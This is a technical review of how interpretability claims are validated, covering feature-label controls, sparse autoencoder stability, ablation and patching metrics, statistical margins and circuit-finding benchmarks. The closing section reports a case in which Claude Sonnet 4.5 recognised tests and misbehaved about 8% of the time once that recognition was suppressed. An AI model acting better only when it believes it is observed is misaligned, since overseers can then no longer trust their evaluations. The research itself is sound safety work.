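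Beating random features doesn't establish what a feature means. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines the common practice of naming a feature after the token most over-represented where the feature is active. A feature passed if that token was more than four times as common there as in the text overall. None of the 16 deliberately meaningless features, including random directions and scrambled copies of real features, passed. The researchers then took the 405 real features with the strongest associations, removed each one's contribution from the model's activations, and checked whether predictions of its own token worsened more than other predictions. This happened for 45% of the features, compared with 0.5% of matched controls.

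The association was therefore some evidence for a label, but the intervention did not support most of the labels that passed. Some of those labels may still be right, since an intervention can miss small effects. Rejecting all 16 meaningless features also seems to have been rather easy, because even the noisy copies of real features kept little of the original association.

### A method that reads only the text

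The most serious challenge to many claims comes from a baseline that doesn't use the model's internals. If a probe on activations detects lies in sales conversations, researchers can compare it with a classifier that counts words, or with a second language model that reads the same transcript. Because the seller's instructions mention a defect that the seller then denies, a careful reader may be able to detect the lie without the activations. If reading the transcript works as well as the probe, the probe adds nothing as a lie detector, though this doesn't affect the causal claim that zeroing feature 4,127 reduces lying.

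A closely related baseline uses only the token embeddings, before any layer has processed them. Méloux and colleagues applied it to the well-known finding that a probe can predict a place's latitude and longitude from a language model's activations on the place's name. In Pythia 160M, the embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, where 1 is perfect prediction. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer, and the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. By the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random copies, so there is little doubt that it learned some geography beyond what the embeddings contain. But the gap is so many standard deviations mostly because the random copies varied little, and a reader who saw only the final layer's score would credit the layers with far more than they contributed.

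Beating a text-only baseline means little if the baseline is weak. A probe that outperforms word counts may still do worse than a good language model given the same text, and the comparison may need repeating as language models improve. Even a clear improvement over the baseline shows only that the activations hold information that this particular baseline did not extract from the text.

### Other random seeds

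Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers, and a different random seed gives a different starting point. Cross-seed agreement is the extent to which autoencoders that differ only in their seed end up with the same features. Papers measure it in several ways. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three:

- the average cosine similarity between each feature's direction and its nearest counterpart in the other run
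- the share of features whose nearest counterpart has a similarity above 0.7
- the share that also have the same partner whether researchers pair the features by encoder or by decoder, with both similarities above 0.7

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used essentially the strictest of these measures. They trained two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each on the same layer of Pythia 160M, with the same data in the same order. The two shared only 42% of their features. For autoencoders with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight.

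Many of the features without a good match in the other run still looked interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. The feature it was paired with in the other run responded to fragments of words. Someone who trained only the second autoencoder might have missed the first feature, so a single run may not be enough to list everything a model represents.

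In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on a layer of GPT-2 and estimated each feature's probability of reappearing in another run, which averaged about 0.75. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. This result doesn't overturn Paulo and Belrose's lower figures, because Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and smaller autoencoders, and compared only decoder directions.

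They also found that removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words. Individually, they rarely reappeared across runs, but as a group they covered much the same region of activation space every time. The autoencoders seem to have picked up something in that region but divided it into features differently.

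Agreement also depends on how many features can be active at once. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), agreement rose with the amount of training data when that limit was 64 or 128, but stayed near zero when it was 256. In the same paper, six statistics from a single autoencoder predicted which features would be stable with an AUROC of 0.869, which could help researchers who can do only one training run. AUROC is the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one, so guessing would score 0.5.

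If feature 4,127 turned out to be missing from other autoencoder runs, researchers should stop calling it the model's deception feature. They could still claim that zeroing it reduces false answers, since that depends only on the effect of the edit. Finding the feature in every run would be encouraging but wouldn't prove that it is a real unit of the model's computation, because the runs share a model, a dataset and a training objective, and may share a bias.

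### Data from another source

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, labelled neurons by the passages that activated them most, and repeated this with several collections of text. A neuron often seemed to represent one simple concept in one collection and something quite different in another. The researchers attributed this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the narrowness of ordinary collections, which cover only a small fraction of the sentences people could write.

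Heap and colleagues found a feature in a random network that activated most on passages containing "Stark". These were about an orchestra from Starkville, a lighting designer at a firm called Stark Raving Solutions, and the superhero Tony Stark. In a collection of film reviews, it would have looked like a superhero feature. Varied data doesn't guarantee a good label either. The feature's automatic description, written from varied web text, was about people or entities that possess or have authority over something.

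Testing on a held-out part of the same dataset doesn't protect against this illusion, because both parts contain the same kind of text. The new text has to come from a different source, preferably one that resembles the model's intended use. If a label fails there, it was too narrow or wrong, though the feature may still represent something. A label that holds could still fail on text from a third source. The invented researchers found and tested feature 4,127 in sales conversations, so testing it in almost any other setting would be informative.

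### Interpretability as statistical inference

Méloux and colleagues think these failures call for a change in how researchers treat explanations in general. In their view an explanation is an estimate, like the effect of a drug in a clinical trial, and researchers should report it with the same care. They would have researchers state which questions about the model the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure a wrong answer. An explanation e then has an average error

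L(e) = E[D(q(model), q(e))],

where q is a question drawn from the stated set, q(model) and q(e) are the answers that the model and the explanation give, and D is the distance between those answers. Researchers would report this error, how much the explanation varies across seeds, datasets and analysis choices, and how the method does on random versions of the model.

Many existing methods fit the scheme. For a linear probe, the question is which label goes with an input, the allowed explanations are linear maps, and the error is the fraction of labels that are wrong.

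Méloux and colleagues argue that many of the fixes so far, including random baselines and limits on the size of probes, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one case at a time. This is their reply to the objection that the field needs better methods rather than more statistics, and it seems right. The remedies also often take little compute. For example, shuffling labels or rotating activations at random doesn't require retraining the model. Under the scheme, researchers can still choose questions that suit their favourite explanation, but readers can see the choice. The scheme exempts exploratory work.

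They also consider beating a random network a weak test, because it can't decide between explanations that fit equally well, like those of the XOR network. In a smaller example, a network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, into two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. An analyst who ablates B finds that A alone reproduces the behaviour perfectly, and an analyst who ablates A finds the same about B. Both have found a simple, accurate circuit that leaves out half of the mechanism. Comparing their circuits with more random networks wouldn't help them find the other half. They would have to leave both components in place, set each one to 0 and to 1 in turn, and observe the output.

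## Testing causes by changing the model's internals

Setting A and B by hand and observing the output is an intervention. Most causal claims about language models also rely on interventions. Researchers overwrite some activations partway through a run, let the model finish, and compare the output with what it would otherwise have been.

An ablation replaces a component's activation with a neutral value, such as zero or its average over many prompts. The later layers then run as usual on the altered activations. If the answer gets worse, the component was contributing to it.

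Activation patching replaces a component's activations with those from a run on a different prompt. In an example from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save one component's activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activations with the saved ones. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is. Papers usually call the original prompt clean and the altered one corrupted. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether the component can restore the original answer. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the model loses that answer without the component's original information.

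An interchange intervention is the same operation as a patch, and many papers use both names for it. In an interchange intervention, however, researchers use a proposed algorithm to predict the model's answer after the patch, as in causal abstraction. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which the model gives the predicted answer.

### Scoring the result

Barez and colleagues propose standard scores for these experiments. Let M be a measure of the behaviour, averaged over prompts. A common choice is the logit difference, which is the raw score (logit) that the model gives the right next word minus the one it gives a particular wrong word. Let S be the set of components under test. Then

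Necessity = 1 − M(S ablated) / M(full model)

Sufficiency = M(everything except S ablated) / M(full model)

Suppose the claim is that 20 attention heads produce a behaviour, and the experiments give these invented results:

| Run | Mean score | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4.0 | |
| The 20 heads ablated | 0.8 | necessity = 1 − 0.8/4.0 = 0.80 |
| Only the 20 heads kept | 3.4 | sufficiency = 3.4/4.0 = 0.85 |
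| 20 random heads ablated | 3.6 | necessity = 1 − 3.6/4.0 = 0.10 |

The last row is the baseline. If ablating any 20 heads had removed most of the model's score, a necessity of 0.80 would be little evidence that these 20 matter more than others. A careful test would also keep only 20 random heads and measure how much of the score remains.

Ablating the heads might also damage everything else the model does. Specificity measures this by comparing the effect on the target behaviour with the effects on some control behaviours, where the effect is the full model's score minus the ablated model's score:

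Specificity = |effect on target| / (|effect on target| + sum of |effects on controls|)

In the example, the effect on the target is 4.0 − 0.8 = 3.2. If the effect on each of two controls is 0.4, specificity is 3.2/(3.2 + 0.4 + 0.4) = 0.80. This score depends on how many controls the researcher includes. With eight controls that each lose 0.4, it falls to 0.50, although the heads are no less specific. It therefore makes sense to report the separate effects as well, and to choose the controls before seeing any results.

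The fourth score applies to methods that rebuild a model's activations, such as sparse autoencoders. Researchers substitute the rebuilt activations for the real ones and measure the model's loss L on ordinary text:

Loss recovery = (L(rebuilt) − L(ablated)) / (L(original) − L(ablated))

If the loss is 3.0 with the original activations, 5.0 with the activations ablated and 3.2 with the autoencoder's reconstructions, recovery is (3.2 − 5.0)/(3.0 − 5.0) = 0.90. A more destructive ablation gives the same autoencoder a higher score. If replacing the activations with noise had raised the loss to 10.0, recovery would have been 0.97.

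The 20 heads in the invented example are a good result by the field's standards. Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time, and that they typically explain 60% to 80% of the variation in behaviour.

### How experimental choices change the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed six choices that anyone testing a circuit has to make, including what to replace the original activations with, whether to replace them at every word or only at some, and whether to cut whole components or single connections. They compared seven well-known studies, and no two had made all six choices the same way.

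Their main case was the most studied circuit in any language model. GPT-2 Small uses it to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary", the name that appears only once. The researchers who found the circuit had ablated everything outside it and recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference, a sufficiency of 0.87.

The replacement value determines what the ablation removes. Zeros remove everything the component supplies, and can leave the model in a state it never reaches on real text. An average over similar prompts, or the activations from one of them, removes only what varies between those prompts. In this task the next word is always a name, so an average ablation preserves the contribution of a component that supplies "the next word is a name". That component would look irrelevant under average ablation but essential under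 zero ablation. Miller and colleagues therefore say that the choice depends on whether the circuit is supposed to include the components that make the model output a name at all.

The choice of corrupted prompt matters for the same reason. The original study used corrupted prompts with three different names, so that no name was repeated. Makelov and colleagues used prompts that differ only in which of the two names comes first. A head that signals only that some name is repeated has the same activations whichever name comes first, so patching it between their prompts would have no effect, even if the model relies on it. Patching the same head with the three-name prompts could have an effect.

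Researchers can cut a whole component (a node), which changes the input to every later component that uses its output, or a single connection (an edge), which changes the input to only one. When Miller and colleagues cut edges instead of nodes, the circuit's score rose substantially. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, with edges cut at specific words, had a median score well above 100%, meaning the circuit alone favored the right name more strongly than the full model did.

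The last of these choices is the metric. Lan and colleagues warn that switching between logits and probabilities can reverse the ranking of components. If an ablation cuts the logit difference between two names from 6 to 3, necessity measured by logit difference is 0.50. Considering only those two names, the probability of the right one falls from 99.8% to 95.3%, so necessity measured by probability is about 0.05.

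The score even depends on whether logit differences are averaged before or after they are converted to percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 1.0, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.5. Averaging first gives 2.25/2.5, or 90%. Taking percentages first gives 75% and 150%, which average 112.5%. The original study averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by taking percentages first. The scores also varied widely from prompt to prompt, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can match the model well on average but badly on many individual prompts.

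Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until someone specifies the ablation and the metric. They demonstrated this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so they knew how it worked. One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters. These are the same for every input, so patching the connection from another input changes nothing, but zeroing it breaks the model. Earlier researchers had counted this connection as part of the true circuit and concluded that three automatic search methods could not fully recover it. But those methods relied on patching, and when the true circuit was also defined by patching, all three recovered it perfectly.

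Scores that depend on these choices aren't necessarily arbitrary. Setting a component's output to zero tests something different from setting it to its average, and readers can interpret the score if they know which the researchers did. Some choices also follow from the claim being tested. If a circuit is described as a set of connections, researchers should test it by cutting connections. It is harder to argue that changing the order of averaging tests something different about the mechanism. If a circuit scores 90% with one order and 112.5% with the other, the researchers should publish the spread over prompts.

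### Causes that an ablation can miss

A real cause can look unnecessary, as in the network with components A and B. Ablating either one alone leaves the output unchanged, so each has a necessity of 0, although ablating both destroys the behaviour. Keeping only A preserves the output, so A's sufficiency is 1. If the effects of components simply added up, necessity and sufficiency would be equal, so a large gap between them suggests that something else can do the same job.

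Requiring a circuit to be minimal makes this worse. Lan and colleagues describe a condition, from work on hypothesis testing, that removing any component from a proposed circuit must make its behaviour match the model's less closely. A and B together fail this condition because removing either one doesn't worsen the match. A alone passes, so the test rejects the complete mechanism and accepts half of it.

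A and B are both active all the time, but language models can also contain backup components that do little in an ordinary run and take over when another component is missing. Ablating a component activates its backup, so the experiment measures a model that has partly compensated for the damage. Makelov and colleagues cite work showing that patching whole components in large language models can produce false negatives for this reason.

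Researchers can ablate suspected backups together with the main component, but they can't try every combination. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Cutting only the connection from the component to the output can help with a true backup, because the backup's input doesn't change, so it stays inactive. This method doesn't help with A and B, since B is active regardless.

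### When a patch works for the wrong reason

A patch can also produce the predicted answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. This problem became prominent once researchers began to patch single directions within a component instead of the whole component. A popular method, distributed alignment search, uses training to adjust the direction until patching along it makes the model give the desired answer.

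Makelov and colleagues built a network with three hidden units to show what can go wrong. For an input x, the hidden units hold (x, 0, x). The output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus the third, so the network returns x. The signal runs through the third unit, because the first has no connection to the output and the second is always zero.

Suppose we now patch along the direction that combines the first two units equally, copying from an input of 5 into a run on 1. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly what an input of 5 should give. Yet the patch didn't change the third unit, which carries the signal. It used the difference between the inputs in the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second unit.

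They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the task with the two names. They trained a direction in an MLP layer, the part of a transformer layer that processes each position in the text separately, to carry the order of the names. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the entire MLP layer, which includes the direction, increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, patching along the rest reduced the preference by only 13.5%.

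In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion". They applied the same check to the third hidden unit, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the right answer. Removing the part of that direction that can't affect the output cuts its effect by 80%, so the patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. The check therefore rejects the correct explanation as well. They also pointed out that patching along the trained direction in GPT-2 made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of trials, which they took as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this second objection, arguing that several components usually share a signal and that three with an effect of this size would be enough to change the answer.

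The reply is right that the check is unreliable, at least in the toy network, but this doesn't account for the −8%. Anyone who claims that this layer normally carries the order of the names has to explain why transferring everything in the layer doesn't transfer the order. Two signals in the layer might cancel each other out, but Makelov and colleagues find this implausible.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) generalized this comparison by proving that if researchers split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. One part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts have an opposite effect. In one of their examples, a small Qwen model reads a film review, and patching the whole activation just before the output has an effect of exactly 1 on their scale.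 Patching a trained direction within that activation has an effect of 2.98, so the rest must contribute about −2.

Most of the excess came from how the direction was trained. Distributed alignment search usually rewards making the desired answer as likely as possible, so it favours directions with exaggerated effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of changing the whole input, the excess before the output mostly disappeared across fourteen models. Deeper inside the models, patching the whole activation had no detectable effect at 4,630 locations, but the usual training produced an apparent effect at 4,300 of them. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the whole-activation effect next to every trained one, and not treating a trained effect as evidence about a location where patching the whole activation has no effect.

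This comparison takes little effort and seems well worth doing, though it can't settle every case. In the three-unit network, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole activation, so the comparison doesn't detect it. Conversely, a direction that Makelov and colleagues had validated by other means also has a larger effect than its whole activation (140.7% versus 123.6%).

An intervention can succeed through the wrong mechanism because interventions often put the model in a state that ordinary inputs never produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found this across a wide range of methods and notes that some patching experiments multiply a feature's value by up to 15. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers could tell when this matters. They planted hidden pathways in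 four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which successful interventions had depended on them.

On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard measures of how far a patched activation lies from ordinary ones were worse than guessing at detecting successes that came from the wrong mechanism (AUROC 0.21 to 0.46). Liu and Chen got better results by rerunning each intervention while holding later neurons within the range seen in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measuring how much of the model's preference disappeared. This method's AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of their usual range. When only the combination of neurons was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models, and more elaborate versions of the method fixed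 this only in some cases.

Training a direction in the altered models made the problem worse. On the "he" or "she" task, with the easily detected kind of pathway, 81% to 100% of distributed alignment search's successes came mainly through those pathways. This shows what training will do if such a pathway exists, but it is little evidence of how common such pathways are. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual range. In an unmodified Qwen model, about 30% did on one grammar task, but only after Liu and Chen had excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal from the search.

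### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a whole explanation at once, whereas a patch usually tests one part at a time. The researcher first states which facts about the input matter to each part of the model. If the explanation is right, two inputs that agree on those facts should be interchangeable for that part. The researcher then replaces each part's activations with those from a randomly chosen input that agrees on the relevant facts, and checks whether the model behaves as before.

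Suppose we hypothesize that the heads in GPT-2 Small that steer the answer away from the repeated name carry only that name's position, first or second. An interchange test would copy their activations from a sentence with the opposite order, which should change the answer. Causal scrubbing would copy them from a sentence with different names and a different setting but the same order, which should leave the answer unchanged. If the model starts making mistakes, the heads were carrying something else that it needs. The interchange test could still succeed in that case, because it shows only that the position matters.

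Every replacement comes from a real run, so each activation is natural on its own, although the combination might not be. A hypothesis that every detail of the input matters to every part of the model would still pass too easily, because each input is then equivalent only to itself and the test changes nothing. A good score is therefore stronger evidence when the hypothesis allows many replacements.

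The full version treats every path from input to output separately, because one component may pass different information along different paths. In each layer of GPT-2 Small, a path can go through one of 12 attention heads or none, and then through the MLP or around it. That makes 26 options per layer and 26¹², or about 10¹⁷, paths through all 12 layers. Miller and colleagues left this approach out of their experiments because it is often intractable.

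### How many trials are enough

All of these scores are averages over a sample of prompts, and many papers report them without a margin of error. Suppose a researcher runs 100 trials of a score between 0 and 1 and gets a mean of 0.85. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin that holds however the scores are distributed. With n independent trials and an allowed error rate δ, it is

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

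For n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.14, so the true mean could be anywhere from 0.71 to 0.99. Reducing the margin to 0.05 takes 738 trials. A researcher who tests all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small and reports the best one can correct for this by dividing δ by 144, which widens the margin at 100 trials to 0.21.

The formula also assumes that the researcher chose the number of trials in advance. In practice, researchers check the results as they come in and stop when the results look good. Each check gives a lucky run another chance to pass the threshold, but the 95% guarantee covers only one check. *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee's method, fixes this with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that they all contain the true value.

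The simplest version divides the 5% among all possible stopping points. The interval after n trials gets an error allowance of 6δ/(π²n²), and these allowances add up to δ, because the sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6. This protection makes the intervals wider. After 100 trials, the margin is 0.26 instead of 0.14.

A second version uses betting to recover most of the lost precision. For each candidate value m of the true mean, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on whether the next score will be above or below m, choosing each bet using only the earlier scores. If m is the true mean, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The method therefore rules out every m at which the gambler has reached 20, and the remaining values form the interval. When the scores vary little, wrong values of m are easy to bet against, so the interval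 shrinks quickly.

Asiaee compared the two versions on the digit classifier and the GPT-2 circuit described earlier. Here are the numbers of trials each needed before it could certify a result with 95% confidence:

| Claim | Simple version | Betting |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed classifier agrees with the original at least 90% of the time (10% swap chance) | 1,219 | 93 |
| The same, at least 95% | 9,849 | 342 |
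| 13-head circuit restores at least 90% of the behaviour | 1,875 | 102 |
| The same, at least 95% | more than 2,000 | 357 |

When each unit had a 50% chance of being swapped, none of the compressed classifiers could be certified at 90%. Asiaee also tested the guarantee in 500 runs per setting, including runs in which the interval was checked after every 10 trials and testing stopped at the first favourable result. The intervals contained the true value at least as often as guaranteed in every setting.

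Concentrating on likely failures was less useful. In one comparison, plain random sampling needed a median of 88 trials to show that a poor compression agreed with the original less than 70% of the time, while a sampler that learned from past failures needed 118. To certify a good compression, random sampling needed 1,217 trials and the adaptive sampler needed 3,800. There were only five runs of each, but the results give little reason to expect that the adaptive sampler will save time.

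The GPT-2 results also show how little we can conclude from a narrow interval. The method limits each prompt's score to between 0 and 1, so a patch that overshoots to 150% counts as a perfect recovery. A circuit of just 3 heads restored 96.4% of the behaviour, compared with 97.2% for the 13-head circuit. Those 3 heads are near the end of the computation and copy the chosen name to the output. Their clean activations already contain the earlier heads' result, so restoring them brings back the answer without restoring the heads that computed it.

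## Scoring methods on tasks with known answers

Researchers know what the 3-head circuit leaves out only because earlier work had established roughly what each head does. Nobody knows that much about most models, so a method could be wrong without anyone noticing. It therefore makes sense to test a method first where the right answer is known. Researchers can build a network to a known design, use inputs whose concepts they have labelled, or agree on a task where success is easy to measure.

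### Networks built to a plan

*Tracr* (2023), by Lindner and colleagues, presents a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. The program determines what each part of the network does, so researchers can run a circuit-finding method on the network and count the parts it gets right. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that researchers will probably never compile a full language model this way.

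Compiled networks also differ from trained ones. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most weights and activations in compiled networks are zero and that no two features overlap. A method could do well by exploiting the zeros and then fail on a trained network.

Gupta and colleagues therefore trained networks to follow the programs. During training, they ran the same interchange interventions on the program and the network, and penalised the network whenever the two outputs differed. Parts of the network with no counterpart in the program could still influence the answer, so they also patched those parts and penalised any change in the output. The full collection has 86 networks, of which 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified version of GPT-2 Small's circuit for choosing a name.

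A July 2024 evaluation compared five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the benchmark's networks. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter, clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). Edge attribution patching, a fast approximation, did poorly. It estimates the effect of patching a connection by multiplying the change in activation by the slope of the output. Suppose the output is ReLU(a − 1) and the patch moves a from 0 to 3. The true effect is 2, but the slope at 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero. A variant called integrated gradients averages the slope over several points between the two values. With five evenly spaced points, the average slope is 0.8 and the estimate is 2.4, much closer to the true effect. This variant rivalled ACDC in the evaluation.

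These networks are small, and each does only one task. Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders on them, because a network with so few features does not have to represent them in overlapping directions.

### Standard tasks in real language models

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that uses models trained in the usual way, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks are choosing a name, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. One track scores circuits and the other scores features.

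For the circuit track, entrants submit circuits of several sizes, starting at 0.1% of the model's connections. Let m be the logit difference. The faithfulness of a circuit is

f = (m(circuit) − m(everything ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(everything ablated)).

The benchmark averages f over circuit sizes to get a performance ratio, where higher is better, and averages |1 − f| to get a distance from the model, where 0 is best. A circuit with f = 1.5 raises the ratio but is as far from the model as one with f = 0.5. Only the distance suits a claim about how the model works, because a circuit that overshoots doesn't behave like the model.

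Mueller and colleagues also trained a network with a planted circuit, in the style of InterpBench, and measured how well each method ranked the planted connections above the others. These are their scores from April 2025 on the task of choosing a name:

| Method | Planted circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | GPT-2 Small (distance, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
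| Attribution patching with average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Attribution patching from another prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients on inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of every connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |

The methods rank differently in the two columns. Integrated gradients on inputs did best overall across the benchmark's models and tasks, and its distance in GPT-2 was about a tenth of that for attribution patching with averages, but it did worse than that method on the planted circuit. Exact patching had the smallest distance in GPT-2 but did worse than random on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suspect that they ran it on too few examples, since it is very slow. They also acknowledge that the distance favours methods that patch from another prompt, because the benchmark patches the same way when it scores a circuit. One planted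 circuit is limited evidence, but the disagreement is a good reason not to treat a small distance as proof that a circuit is right.

The most recent results come from a competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025). Three teams entered eight circuit methods. Combining several methods gave the best performance ratio for GPT-2 on the names task, 2.43 compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients on inputs. Filtering out connections with inconsistent effects did well on the distance metric. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner because the best method depended on the metric.

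In the feature track, entrants propose where a model stores a variable from a hypothesised algorithm. For addition, the variable might be whether to carry a one. The sum 17 + 25 = 42 involves a carry, while 30 + 47 does not. If the proposal is right, copying the carry features from a run on 30 + 47 into a run on 17 + 25 should make the model answer 32. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, given as a percentage.

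This track includes part of RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark about entities with several labelled attributes, here a city's country, continent and language. Swapping the continent features should change the continent the model gives but not the language. Half of the questions ask about the swapped attribute and half about another, so copying the entire activation can't produce correct answers to both halves. The scores below are for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers. Arad and colleagues reported those in the top row in November 2025, and the rest are from April 2025.

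| Features | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained with a simple non-linear step | 84 | 70 | 72 |
| Directions trained by distributed alignment search | 75 | 58 | 63 |
| Selected neurons | 68 | 53 | 58 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 64 | 50 | 55 |
| Entire activation | 53 | 47 | 47 |

Autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons here or on most of the other tasks. The comparison seems fair, because Mueller and colleagues used the same training procedure to select both. The top row is harder to interpret. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible non-linear method may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this problem on random networks. Running the same method on a random copy of Llama would help to check whether it occurred here.

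Another difficulty with real models is that the "known answer" in this track is a hypothesis about the model, as the addition results show. For Gemma 2 2B, every method scored 33% or less on the carry variable, which is about chance. The methods may have failed to find the variable, or the model may not add by carrying. Researchers can be sure that the variable exists only in a network built to compute it.

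### Benchmarks for sparse autoencoders

*SAEBench* (2025), by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, scores sparse autoencoders on several tests, and developers of new autoencoders commonly report the results. In sparse probing, a classifier must recognise a property of a text, such as its language, from only a few of the autoencoder's features. In spurious correlation removal, researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as a dataset in which every doctor is a man, then remove the features most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation removes the features most tied to one profession and checks that classifiers for other professions still work.

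In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), Chanin audited six of the tests, running each five times on the same autoencoder to measure how much the score depends on the random seed. Two single scores have to differ by about 3.93 times the standard deviation of the five runs before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. For the best version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5, this threshold was 0.008 on a score of 0.80. For targeted probe perturbation with 50 features removed, it was 0.083 on a score of 0.094, so another autoencoder would have to score nearly twice as high before anyone could be confident that it was better.

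With 500 features removed, both removal tests also moved in the wrong direction, giving autoencoders lower scores as training went on. Chanin then used artificial activations made by adding up a few of 16,384 known directions, which makes it possible to build a perfect autoencoder for the 4,096 most common ones. Spurious correlation removal, at its usual setting, ranked this perfect autoencoder below 11 of 35 trained ones. Sparse probing followed true quality much better, but it gave nearly every trained autoencoder more than 99% on single features, including autoencoders that had recovered the directions rather poorly.

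It is hard to say which type of autoencoder scores best on SAEBench. When Chanin trained four similar variants with three seeds each, a different variant scored highest with each seed on several tests. Chanin recommends dropping the two removal tests, which seems right given these results.

SAEBench compares autoencoders only with one another, so the one that scores best may still do worse than a simpler method. AxBench, from January 2025, compares methods of steering, which means pushing a model's output towards a chosen concept. According to Chanin's summary, steering with autoencoder features did worse than prompting the model, and worse than adding the difference between the model's average activations on texts with and without the concept. Chanin also cites a February 2025 study in which probes on autoencoder features did worse than ordinary linear probes when data were scarce, when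 labels were noisy and when the inputs changed.

### Google DeepMind's case for practical tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It mostly measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations using few active features. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says it learned little from this about whether autoencoders were useful, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable.

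The team learned more from practical tests. It had predicted that a probe built from a few readable features would perform better on unfamiliar inputs, but this was mostly false. Results were also poor for unlearning (removing specific knowledge from a model). In 2025, the team published its negative results and gave autoencoders lower priority. It still considers them powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as features that track whether a model knows facts about a person. The team thinks researchers who already know what they are looking for are better off building a dataset for it.

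Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025) that the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models. It now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a safety goal. Success on a proxy task should make researchers more confident that they are getting closer to that goal.

In the team's main example, from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time on the company's existing tests, but it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Autoencoder features did no better than this simple edit. The direction might itself have contained something that causes bad behaviour, though the team doubts this.

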